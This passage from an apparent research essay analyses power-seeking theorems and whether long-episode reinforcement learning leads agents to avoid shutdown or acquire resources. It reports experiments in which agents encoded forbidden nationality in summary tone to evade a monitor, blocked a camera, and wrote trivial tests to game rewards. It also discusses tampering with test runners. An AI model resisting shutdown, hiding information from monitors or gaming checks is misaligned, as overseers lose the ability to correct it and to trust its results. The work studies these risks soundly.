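- If only the final image matters, there are at most 16 images to choose from, so the same counting guarantees at most 16 in 17.
- If the goal can also depend on which actions the agent took, the bias disappears. The dead agent's button presses now count as different histories, and there are $4^9$ of them after either first move.

Once again the agent needs no discount factor near 1, since the objective covers a finite history in full.

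### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals that fit what the agent did in training, because training doesn't choose reward functions at random. They call these goals the *training-compatible goal set*. In their example, the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour in training, but an agent that learned the second goal will ignore a coin placed elsewhere.

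Now put the agent in a new state from which it can either shut down or go on to other new states. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training never visited any of these states, so permuting their rewards gives another goal that fits the training data equally well.
2. Take a goal for which shutdown is optimal, and pick another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. Swap the rewards of the two states.
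3. The agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly at its new location, but could collect it only once at shutdown. If $\gamma$ is high enough, avoiding shutdown is now optimal.
4. With $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ distinct counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

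"High enough" means that the expected number of discounted visits to the state exceeds 1. For a state that the agent reaches at step $k$ and never leaves, that number is $\gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. A state ten steps away qualifies if $\gamma$ is above about 0.82, and a state 100 steps away qualifies if $\gamma$ is above about 0.97. As $\gamma$ rises, more distant states qualify, and the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown also rises.

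Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal and that every goal compatible with its training is equally likely. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, and a new situation so different from training that the agent cannot reach any training state from it. They need the equal-likelihood assumption, which is hard to justify, to get from "most of these goals lead to power-seeking" to "this agent will probably seek power."

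### Thorstad's objections

The fear that AI agents will disempower humanity depends on the strong premise that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower people. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that theorems of this kind don't establish that premise.

One objection is *premise shifting*. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an agent that is already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent seeks power by putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which could be helping humanity or saving whales.

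This objection is right about what the theorems prove, and Turner and colleagues themselves say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. The best reply is that resisting shutdown is already dangerous, because it stops people from correcting an agent with bad goals. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) goes further and concludes that an agent would very probably resist correction, since most possible goals conflict with ours. That conclusion requires an assumption about which goals agents will actually have.

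*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is a convergent goal in one sense, but argues that this convergence predicts little because, in many situations, the agent's options can't be ranked by any suitable notion of power. Prediction is easier if the agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Thorstad's *Dreamland* example challenges the theorem's reliance on counting states. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available in either room, and Proposition 6.9 implies that most agents should go there. In the eight-state example, three Dreamland states would be enough if the agent can also stay in each of them. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour,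 adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. But a sophisticated agent might see that Dreamland is just shutdown under another name, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

Defenders of the theorems can answer that we should count only differences that might plausibly matter to a goal. Turner and Tadepalli do this in their key-and-sword example, where the reward depends on the items held, so many different screens count as one outcome. Extra sheep make no difference to a goal about software or money. This reply works, but defenders who use it can no longer claim to assume almost nothing about goals, because they have to say which features matter to an agent before they can count anything.

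The most serious objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do if those values were permuted doesn't affect its behavior. Thorstad compares helping an old lady across the street with robbing her. Swapping the values a decent person assigns to the two outcomes would turn that person into a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of bad permutations without making a bad character any more likely. Similarly, an agent with a reasonable capacity to learn values might reliably prefer shutdown to harming people.

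The best reply is from Krakovna and Kramar, who permute only rewards that training left undetermined, so the training data give no reason to prefer the original goal to its permutations. But other influences might favor some goals, such as what the model learned from human writing before reinforcement learning, or a tendency to learn simple goals. An agent trained to stop when told might still do so in a new situation, even though other goals fit its training equally well. The objection therefore still applies to the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely, though it doesn't show that the likely ones are safe.

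Thorstad leaves out the average-optimal results and says that Proposition 6.9 covers shutdown in the eight-state example at every discount factor. The count above shows that it doesn't, so the case for shutdown avoidance depends more on farsightedness than Thorstad suggests. The three objections would apply equally to the average-optimal theorem.

### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts the assumption that goals are random and applies ordinary decision theory. Each possible world gets an independent random value, which is equally likely to be above or below the mean. Given any two plans, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, however many worlds each might lead to.

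Gallow finds biases only when an agent has more than two plans to choose from. In those cases, agents tend to favour choices that leave them more options later, which agrees with Turner. They also tend to preserve their own desires and to favour choices that leave less to chance. Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

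The preference for leaving less to chance can favor shutdown over staying alive. Suppose shutdown leads to one certain world, and staying alive allows three plans. If each plan also led to one certain world, shutdown would be best 25% of the time. Suppose instead that each plan leads to one of four worlds with equal probability, and that all values follow a normal distribution. The average of four random values varies half as much as a single one, so the three plans are less likely to be exceptionally good, and shutdown is best about 35% of the time. In an online discussion of a similar decision, Gallow said he did not know which of the two biases would be stronger.

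If shutdown amounts to a single plan, Gallow's own result implies that chance can't reverse the bias towards staying alive, though chance can reduce that bias to almost nothing. Shutdown has a 50% probability of beating any one alternative, so its probability of beating all of them can't be higher than 50%. The argument assumes that the agent chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it.

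Another reply is that Gallow accepts a bias towards having more choices later, and resources such as money or computing power often provide those choices. Whether an agent should acquire resources then depends on what they make possible in its environment, what it must give up to get them, and whether it has enough time left to use them.

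## Whether long agent episodes meet the theorems' premises

An agent trained on 200-turn attempts has more time to use what it acquires than one trained on ten-turn attempts. But the best-known power-seeking theorems describe agents that never stop, always know their exact situation and choose perfectly. The table shows which results need each premise, and whether longer training episodes come closer to meeting it. Turner and colleagues' conclusion about shutdown rests on the average-reward theorem.

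| Premise | Average-reward theorem | Krakovna and Kramar | Turner and Tadepalli | With longer episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the distant future | yes | yes | no | closer, up to the end of the episode |
| Unending time | yes | yes | no | no change |
| Full observation | yes | yes | no | further away |
| Optimal choices | yes | yes | no | further away on long tasks, closer with training |
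| Reward on states | yes | yes | no | little change |
| Many outcomes that shutdown rules out | yes | yes | usually | closer |

### Why an undiscounted episode isn't endless

With GRPO and an outcome reward, the action at turn 1 gets full credit for a success at turn 200, so longer episodes extend the reward horizon. This differs from the average-reward case, which also has a discount factor of 1, because an episode's reward stops when the episode ends.

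Suppose an agent earns 1 point per turn. It can spend 30 turns, earning nothing, to set up a second server that raises its reward to 1.1 points per turn. If the agent maximises long-run average reward, it should set up the server, because 30 lost turns don't affect an average over infinitely many turns. In a 200-turn episode, it would earn 170 × 1.1 = 187 points with the server and 200 without it. Setting up the server is better only if the episode lasts more than 330 turns. Longer episodes make more such investments worthwhile, but any finite episode is too short for some of them.

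We could make the episode endless by adding a final state that gives zero reward forever. Every attempt would then end in that state and have the same average reward, leaving nothing to compare under the theorem.

Alternatively, each way of finishing could have its own terminal state, whose reward repeats forever. Turner and colleagues treat Pac-Man much like this, with a game-over state that shows the final configuration of the game. Maximising average reward then means maximising the outcome reward, and the theorem applies. But successful attempts now end in terminal states too, so the theorem implies only that most reward functions favour some other ending over immediate shutdown, not that the agent has a reason to keep running once it has reached the ending it prefers.

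### Observation, optimality and reward on states

Partial observation can reduce the number of outcomes an agent can choose between. Suppose an agent can shut down or press one of two buttons. One button installs a program and the other deletes it, but a hidden setting decides which is which. An agent that knows the setting can choose either result, while one that doesn't faces the same 50/50 gamble with both buttons. If the values of shutdown, installation and deletion are independent draws from the same normal distribution, shutdown is the best choice a third of the time for the informed agent and half the time for the uninformed one.

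A tool call that reveals the setting restores the lost option, and long episodes leave more time for such calls. But long episodes also tend to involve larger environments and more text that the agent has to drop or summarise, so on balance they probably leave the agent further from full observation. Turner and colleagues leave partially observed tasks to future work, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

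Agents are also far from optimal on long tasks. After training, Mehta and colleagues' agent still failed more than half of the tasks in DeepSWE. This shortfall matters less because Turner and Tadepalli proved that many suboptimal decision rules are retargetable too, including rules that depend only on the expected value of each outcome. They also expect that if a learning procedure converges on a rule with a power-seeking tendency, the tendency will appear after a finite amount of training.

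Retargeting works only for outcomes that training can discover, a limit that also applies to DQN in *Montezuma's Revenge*. If a developer changes the hidden tests, training can produce an agent that writes a different program, so training looks retargetable over programs. But if no sampled attempt rents a server, a reward for renting one has no effect. Longer episodes give the agent more chances to discover such options.

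The premise that reward depends only on the state fits long agent episodes better. A test suite scores the files that an attempt leaves behind, regardless of how the agent produced them. Penalties for malformed tool calls or extra turns do depend on the steps the agent took, but we can include a running total of those penalties in the state.

Penalties cause a different problem for Krakovna and Kramar's proof, which requires non-negative rewards. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of −1 once, and the alternative is a state that gives −0.5 per visit, which the agent would visit ten times. Shutdown is better, with a total reward of −1 compared with −5. In the proof, swapping the two rewards is supposed to make shutdown the worse choice, but here the totals become −0.5 for shutdown and −10 for the alternative, so shutdown is still better.

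### More tool calls and more end states

More tool calls can make later rewards count for earlier actions and let the agent reach more end states. An episode with one two-way choice followed by 99 forced turns has a long reward horizon but only two possible end states. To isolate the effect of the number of end states, suppose an agent can either shut down at once or make a two-way choice at each of $T$ steps. Each sequence of choices leads to a different end state. The agent receives the reward for its end state after step $T$, even if it shuts down at once.

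If the rewards of all these end states, including shutdown, are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. There are $2^T$ ways to finish and one way to shut down, so

$$P(\text{immediate shutdown is best}) = \frac{1}{2^T + 1}$$

This is 1/9 for three steps and 1/1025 for ten. The result is the same for any discount factor above zero, because all the rewards arrive at the same time. The bias against shutdown comes entirely from the number of end states.

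Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers this example. At ten steps, we can swap shutdown's reward with that of any of the 1,024 other endings, so at least 1,024 in every 1,025 permutations favour carrying on. In his dissertation, Turner describes the general pattern, in which a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking as the power at stake increases.

Now suppose shutdown pays immediately, while every other ending still pays after $T$ steps. Let the rewards be uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $2^T$ such rewards averages $2^T/(2^T+1)$, and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma^T$. A uniform reward exceeds a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with probability $1 - x$, so immediate shutdown is best with probability

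$$1 - \gamma^T\,\frac{2^T}{2^T+1}$$

| Steps | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.1% | 13.8% | 23.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.7% | 40.2% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, lengthening the task from three steps to ten makes shutdown less attractive because the agent has more endings to choose from. At 100 steps, the delay outweighs the extra endings, and shutdown is the best choice most of the time. A longer task therefore makes shutdown less attractive only if the discount factor is close enough to 1 for the task's length.

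These figures also depend on treating shutdown as a single state. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead models it as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. This suits a coding agent better, because the files left behind depend on when it is interrupted.

Suppose the agent can stop at any step, each unfinished version of the files has its own random reward, and all rewards again count equally no matter when the agent stops. There are $2^T - 1$ unfinished versions and $2^T$ finished ones. Stopping early is best with probability 7/15 at three steps and 1023/2047, or just under half, at ten. Stopping immediately is still best with probability only 1/2047 at ten steps.

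### When the reward is for passing tests

Developers of coding agents don't choose reward functions at random, so Thorstad's objection to permuted values applies here. Permuting a test-based reward could give points for broken programs, and we can infer little from that about an agent rewarded for working ones.

When we know the reward, we can calculate the incentive directly. The gain from avoiding an interruption is the expected reward for continuing minus the reward for stopping now. The table applies this to attempt A at the leap-year bug, using the critic's estimates from the earlier example. We assume the trainer runs the hidden tests on whatever files an interrupted attempt leaves behind.

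| Interruption just before | Chance of passing if the agent continues | Reward if it stops | Gain from avoiding interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Turn 4, which fixes the bug | 0.7 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Turn 5, which runs the existing tests | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Turn 6, which submits | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |

An interruption forfeits the reward only if it comes before the fix. Here, a later interruption even helps slightly, because the agent might otherwise ruin its own work, as attempt C did. If the policy made no such mistakes, a later interruption would not change the expected reward. A penalty of 0.02 per turn would then make every turn after the fix a loss, so the agent should finish as soon as it can.

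But the agent can't see the hidden tests, so it may not know that it has finished. Suppose its current fix would pass in 80% of the situations that look the same to it, and two turns of testing would raise this to 95%. Testing then adds 0.15 to its expected reward, while the extra turns subtract 0.04, so the agent still has an incentive to avoid interruption. This incentive also lasts longer if the trainer counts every interrupted attempt as a failure, because the agent then has to submit its fix before it gets any reward.

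*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* uses an open-ended game to explain why an agent would avoid shutdown. An agent still collecting reward has a reason to keep the game going, since it can't affect its reward after the game ends. In a coding task, however, there is a point after which the agent has no more reward to gain, and the agent normally ends the episode itself by submitting.

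The pass/fail reward also limits how much an agent can gain from power. An agent that already passes a task 90% of the time can gain at most 0.1 in expected reward from extra resources, while one that passes 1% of the time could gain up to 0.99. The incentive to acquire resources can therefore be strongest on tasks that are nearly impossible without them.

The value of preventing shutdown is similarly limited. Suppose something interrupts one attempt in 20 just before the fix, when the chance of passing is 0.7. Preventing the interruption raises expected reward by 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. If prevention takes two turns and each turn reduces reward by 0.02, the agent loses 0.04, which is more than it gains.

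### A sealed sandbox

A coding agent might train in a container with no network access, a fixed amount of computing power, and a full reset at the end. It can't reach money or accounts, and it loses anything it acquires at the reset. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can cover the agent's choice between stopping immediately and working on the code, if training can be retargeted across the possible programs. The theorem then predicts only that most targets lead the agent to keep working, because the container has no outside resources to take.

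*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) analyses a similar arrangement with an agent called BoMAI. BoMAI works in a closed room, and its episode is over by the time the door opens. It could start a plan to gain power outside, but all its rewards for that episode would be final before the plan could succeed. Outside power is therefore useless for earning reward, provided the agent has learned that the room works this way.

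Many actions inside the container are also easy to undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01. The proof assumes that the episode never ends, but it shows why an edit that the agent can immediately revert barely changes its power, while shutdown can change it a lot.

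The sealed sandbox has one important weakness, the evaluator. In the software environment of *MCP-Universe RL*, for example, the hidden tests run in the same container as the agent. If an agent can alter the test runner, it may be able to pass without fixing the bug. A bounded episode doesn't remove the incentive to do this, because the agent gets the reward when the tests run.

BoMAI has a related problem. The agent might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer, not the one the operator gave. If something outside could still change the stored number after the door opened, the agent might again see outside power as useful.

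The incentive to tamper comes from the actual reward and from the agent's access to the program that computes it, so explaining it doesn't require a theorem about random goals.

### A task on the live web

Suppose an agent has to find and book a hotel room on real websites, and one site blocks its account after too many searches. Setting up a second account would take five turns, with a penalty of 0.01 each, and would raise the chance of a successful booking from 0.5 to 0.8. The net gain is 0.25, so the agent has a clear reason to acquire the account. Once the booking is confirmed, the account adds no more reward for this task, but resetting the agent's browser won't remove it.

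None of the theorems fully covers this case:

- The results of Turner and colleagues assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. They also note that irregular randomness makes it hard to satisfy the average-reward theorem's matching condition, and live websites change unpredictably.
- Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't require a finite environment, but they don't see how to apply it to partially observed problems with infinitely many states.
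- Krakovna and Kramar consider agents in new situations, which could describe a sandbox-trained agent on the live web. But their proof assumes that the agent can't get back to any situation from training. On the open web, it might download the same public code repository it trained on and recreate one.

The theorems are still relevant to live tasks. The average-reward theorem applies at a fork between two separate sets of outcomes, one of which contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. The web has many such actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. The bound on differences in POWER between reversible states does not cover them.

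It is harder to predict which resources an agent would prefer. Money can buy a room, but some sites require a trusted account. If each resource allows something the other doesn't, counting options doesn't rank them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes this limit on prediction. Prediction would be easier if the agent could gain near-absolute power, but a hotel booking doesn't offer that.

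Being able to shut the agent down also protects people less on the live web than in a sandbox. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* argues that an agent that doesn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would stop it as soon as they noticed a problem. But a payment made on the live web may be final before anyone notices.

### A memory that persists across tasks

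For an agent that keeps the same notes across 20 tasks and passes each with probability 0.6, the incentive to avoid a permanent shutdown depends on how training adds up the rewards.

If each task is a separate episode, a shutdown between tasks does not lower the agent's score on the training objective. The agent also gets no credit when its notes help with later tasks, although selection among training runs could still favour such notes.

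If all 20 tasks form one episode, a shutdown after the first task loses an expected 19 × 0.6 = 11.4 successes, and a shutdown after the 19th loses an expected 0.6. Unlike in the coding example, finishing the current task doesn't remove the incentive to stay on while other tasks remain. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can apply if training is retargetable across the possible final results, but the average-reward theorem still doesn't apply, because the rewards end after the 20th task. Memory-R2's multi-session episodes have the same basic form.

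The average-reward theorem comes closest to fitting if the tasks never end and training maximises the long-run success rate, though the agent would still need to act optimally in a finite environment that it could fully observe. We don't need the theorem for this particular reward, because permanent shutdown gives an average reward of zero, while continuing to work gives 0.6 per task. Shutdown is therefore worse than any policy that sometimes succeeds. The theorem covers only most permutations of a reward function, so knowing the actual reward strengthens the case for avoiding shutdown here, whereas it weakened that case in the sandbox.

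A penalty per turn doesn't necessarily change this. If each turn subtracts 0.02, a 20-turn task that earns 0.6 loses 0.4 and still gains 0.2. The penalty gives the agent a reason to finish each task quickly and start the next one. Shutdown becomes the better choice only if tasks take more than 30 turns on average, because the penalty then exceeds the 0.6 earned.

A temporary shutdown, by contrast, need not change the agent's long-run average reward. If people switch the agent off for a week and then restart it with its notes intact, the finite delay has no effect on an average over infinite time, so an average-optimal agent would have no reason to resist. In the theorem's terms, the agent never entered a terminal state. But if the restart erased notes that the agent could never recover, and its success rate fell permanently from 0.6 to 0.5, an average-optimal agent would give up any finite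 number of tasks to prevent that loss.

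## From the training objective to the trained model's behaviour

An agent whose tasks never end would score higher by avoiding permanent shutdown, but training won't necessarily teach it to do so. The behaviour first has to occur during training. Training then has to give the model a goal, or just a habit, that carries over to new situations.

### From rewarded consequences to power-seeking

The case for expecting long-episode training to produce power-seeking agents rests on four premises:

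1. Pretraining ignores the consequences of outputs. The model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the update treats the earlier tokens as given. It never favours a prediction for making later text easier to predict.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards consequences. On average, training reinforces a turn according to how much it raised the final reward.
3. Longer tasks strengthen this effect. In a one-step task, an action has to be good on its own merits. In a 200-turn task, most of an action's credit can come from what it makes possible later.
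4. Agents that pursue outcomes seek power, because power helps with most outcomes.

Three quantities matter here: task length, the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and how much general problem-solving the tasks require. Training on varied problems could make a model's attention to consequences carry over from one task to another. If the argument is right, current models should already show mild signs of power-seeking, such as starting a task by getting access to a server they expect to need.

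The first two premises accurately describe the training objectives. A pretrained model can still write like someone who wants power, because such people appear in its training text, but its training objective doesn't reward gaining power.

The third premise describes a difference of degree. Even in single-response mathematics, reinforcement learning credits an early token for its effect on the final answer. A longer episode lets training credit a wider range of effects, but only those that occur before the episode ends. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* similarly argues that seeking power helps an agent only if its goals concern a period long enough both to gain the power and to use it. If an agent has to fetch coffee within five minutes and can't take over the world in that time, taking over doesn't help.

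In this argument, habits from pretraining can also limit how much reinforcement learning changes an agent's behaviour. Pretraining comes first and seems to leave stronger habits than reinforcement learning does. Behaving like a decent assistant also lowers reward only slightly on most tasks, so training puts little pressure on the agent to stop. For example, an agent that cares about people can fix a leap-year bug just as well as one that doesn't. The concern is that developers will weaken these habits by training agents harder on longer tasks, because this makes the agents more useful.

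A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggests a more hopeful possibility, in which reinforcement learning does produce agents that pursue outcomes, but with human-like goals inherited from imitating people. Such agents could still have reasons to acquire power, though they would want it for different purposes.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The step from the second premise to the fourth is the weakest, because updating a model based on outcomes does not necessarily make it pursue them. The policy gradient uses the reward only to scale updates. These updates strengthen whatever computation produced the rewarded responses, but nothing in the formula makes the model represent the reward or have it as a goal.

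Suppose two agents fix the leap-year bug with the same six turns. One is trying to get a high score, and the other has learned to read the error, find the function and correct it. They receive the same reward, so training on that reward does not favour either one.

To tell whether an agent is optimising reward or trying to do the task, we would need a situation in which the two conflict. For example, we could let the agent choose between leaving a bug in place and having a pass recorded, or fixing the bug and having a failure recorded. An agent that reliably takes the first option is optimising reward. Ordinary reward hacking, such as writing code that returns the expected test outputs, is weaker evidence, because an agent could find an unintended way to pass without caring about the score itself.

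Language models complicate this objection. A robot trained from scratch can't reason about reward when training starts, so there is no such reasoning to reinforce. A pretrained language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning and about AI systems that pursue reward. If it reasons about what the grader will reward and then succeeds, training can strengthen that reasoning.

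The objection also leaves much of the case for power-seeking intact. An agent whose goal is to get the bug fixed has the same reason to avoid an early interruption as one whose goal is the score. Krakovna and Kramar's argument, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also sets out, covers both agents because it only requires the learned goal to be consistent with the training. The argument fails only if the agent has learned no such goal, only habits tied to particular situations.

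So whether long episodes lead to power-seeking depends partly on what kind of policy training produces, and that takes experiments to find out.

### Cutting the reward horizon to one step

MONA, which trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, gives the most direct test of the reward horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks that reward a *multi-step hack*, an undesired strategy in which at least two steps have to work together. The two methods maximise different quantities at step $t$:

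$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what follows. The MONA paper proves that an agent choosing an action under this method has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

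In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The tests earn a reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. The code's reward is the fraction of those tests it passes, minus 0.002 per character. Both methods use these rewards, and differ only in that ordinary training also credits the test-writing step with the reward for the code.

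After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. Sorting the list would have taken eight more characters, which would have lowered its reward by 0.016. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

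The second task is to judge loan applications without using nationality. The agent first writes a summary, and a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The agent then accepts or rejects the application based on the summary alone. By design, the applicant's finances predict the correct label 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

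The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while receiving almost no penalty from the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

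One run of this experiment also bears on the pretraining buffer. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The agent still didn't mention it openly and still encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality, which shaped what it tried during training. If so, the agent kept its earlier habit of not mentioning nationality openly, but still learned to use it through reinforcement learning.

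The third task varies the horizon. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Suppose the intended solution takes 6 steps and returns 0.94, while the hack takes 15 steps and returns 1.85. The reward for the second box then comes too late to count for an agent that considers only the next ten steps.

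Farquhar and colleagues tried horizons from 1 to 50 steps, and blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon was enough for the agent to learn the intended behaviour. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but some horizons gave good performance without hacking even when there was a lot of noise. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons were safe.

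This is good evidence that a longer reward horizon can favour disabling oversight. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the main grid experiments computed the value of every state directly. An agent produced this way has no pretrained habits and is guaranteed to find the best plan within its horizon. Training a neural network on the grid with PPO gave similar results, but the experiments with language models had only two steps per episode. In the coding task, the model was also prompted to be a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve.

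### What MONA costs

The approval must not depend on an action's actual consequences, which rules out many of the credit methods used to train agents. In one version of the loan task, a frozen model made the decision from each summary, and its decision was used as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model, and the hack returned. Running continuations from a restored state gives better estimates of credit, but it also makes an action's score depend on its real consequences, as does rewarding the agent for the number of tests that pass after each edit.

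MT-GRPO credits a search partly for the answer it leads to. Setting the coefficient $c$ on that credit to 0 would give the search a one-step horizon, as in MONA. But the search's own reward would still depend on whether the results contain the answer, rather than on an overseer's judgement of whether the search was a good idea.

MONA's main drawback is that it depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval matched the long-run value of each action under the best policy, MONA would find the best policy. If it matched the value under an expert's policy, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. An ordinary agent can do better still by finding strategies that no one foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players at the time but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably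 never learn such a move.

MONA also can't prevent one-step hacks. In the coding task, the agent could still write code that checks for each test input and returns the expected output. For these reasons, and because the researchers thought the systems of early 2025 posed limited risks, they did not recommend MONA for those systems.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, but that a model that has acquired a character of its own might pursue them anyway. An agent may therefore have long-term goals after training on immediate reward, or lack them after training on long-term reward.

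### Instrumental answers during OLMo-3's training

If reinforcement learning tends to make language models seek power, the tendency might show up as training proceeds. InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, was an early attempt to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing separately built models is a weak test of this, because the models also differ in data, size and earlier training.

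*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) instead followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its developers first fine-tuned it on examples, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and finally used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. They released checkpoints saved during this training, and the paper tested 16 of them on the same 76 InstrumentalEval prompts.

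The prompts cover avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception. In one, the model is organising a conference and must say how it would handle climate sceptics, including any steps people might not notice. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring at least 0.5 as instrumental. As a check, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers.

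| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers | Rate | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19 of 76 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| DPO | 29 of 76 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 of 76 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% | 65.8% |
| Step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Step 275 | 29 of 76 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 61.8% |
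| Step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a fall below the starting level. The fall is much better supported than the rise. Most of the rise came from DPO, before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is six to nine answers higher than its neighbours, a difference that could easily be chance.

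The judges also agreed least at the peak, on 55.3% of answers, compared with an average of 68.75% over all checkpoints. This is barely above chance. GPT-4o marked 46.1% of answers at the peak as instrumental, so a second judge marking answers at random would agree with it between 46% and 54% of the time, whatever share the second judge marked.

The DPO checkpoint is the natural baseline for measuring the effect of reinforcement learning, and using it makes the fall larger, from 29 answers to 9. The researchers' tests compare the final model with supervised fine-tuning. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for the two tests, while the body of the paper gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the tests were one-sided and could detect only a decrease. A simpler check uses the 16 prompts on which the judge's verdict changed, 13 from instrumental to not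 instrumental and 3 the other way. An imbalance at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time by chance.

The larger OLMo-3-32B-Think showed a similar fall, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of training. The researchers did not test its intermediate checkpoints. They also checked whether the harmful wording of some prompts explained the pattern in the 7B model, but adjusting for a simple measure of wording left the difference unchanged.

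The response length limit could explain some of the fall. Alparslan and colleagues stopped each response at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length before answering. If reinforcement learning made the reasoning longer, more of the final model's responses would have been cut off before reaching a plan that the judge could mark as instrumental. Comparing response lengths across checkpoints, or raising the limit, would show whether the limit matters.

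Even taken at face value, the result tests only part of the argument. It counts against the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more instrumental reasoning. But each prompt calls for a single written answer, so the study measures what the model writes, not what it does with tools. The training also rewarded correct answers to problems where, as the researchers point out, gaining resources or avoiding shutdown would rarely help. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether longer tasks strengthen the effect.

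### Longer tasks and longer training

Several studies from 2026 find more reward hacking on longer tasks, but most of them vary task length in testing, not in training. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents carry out chains of up to seven steps. Exploits generally become more common as the chain gets longer, and the increase is steeper for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

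Hidden checks, rather than length itself, may cause the exploits. Exploit rates jump at the fifth step and then level off. The fifth step is the first that the benchmark checks against something the agent can't see, such as hidden data. Before that, the agent can verify its own work. A short task with a hidden check might therefore produce as many exploits as a long one.

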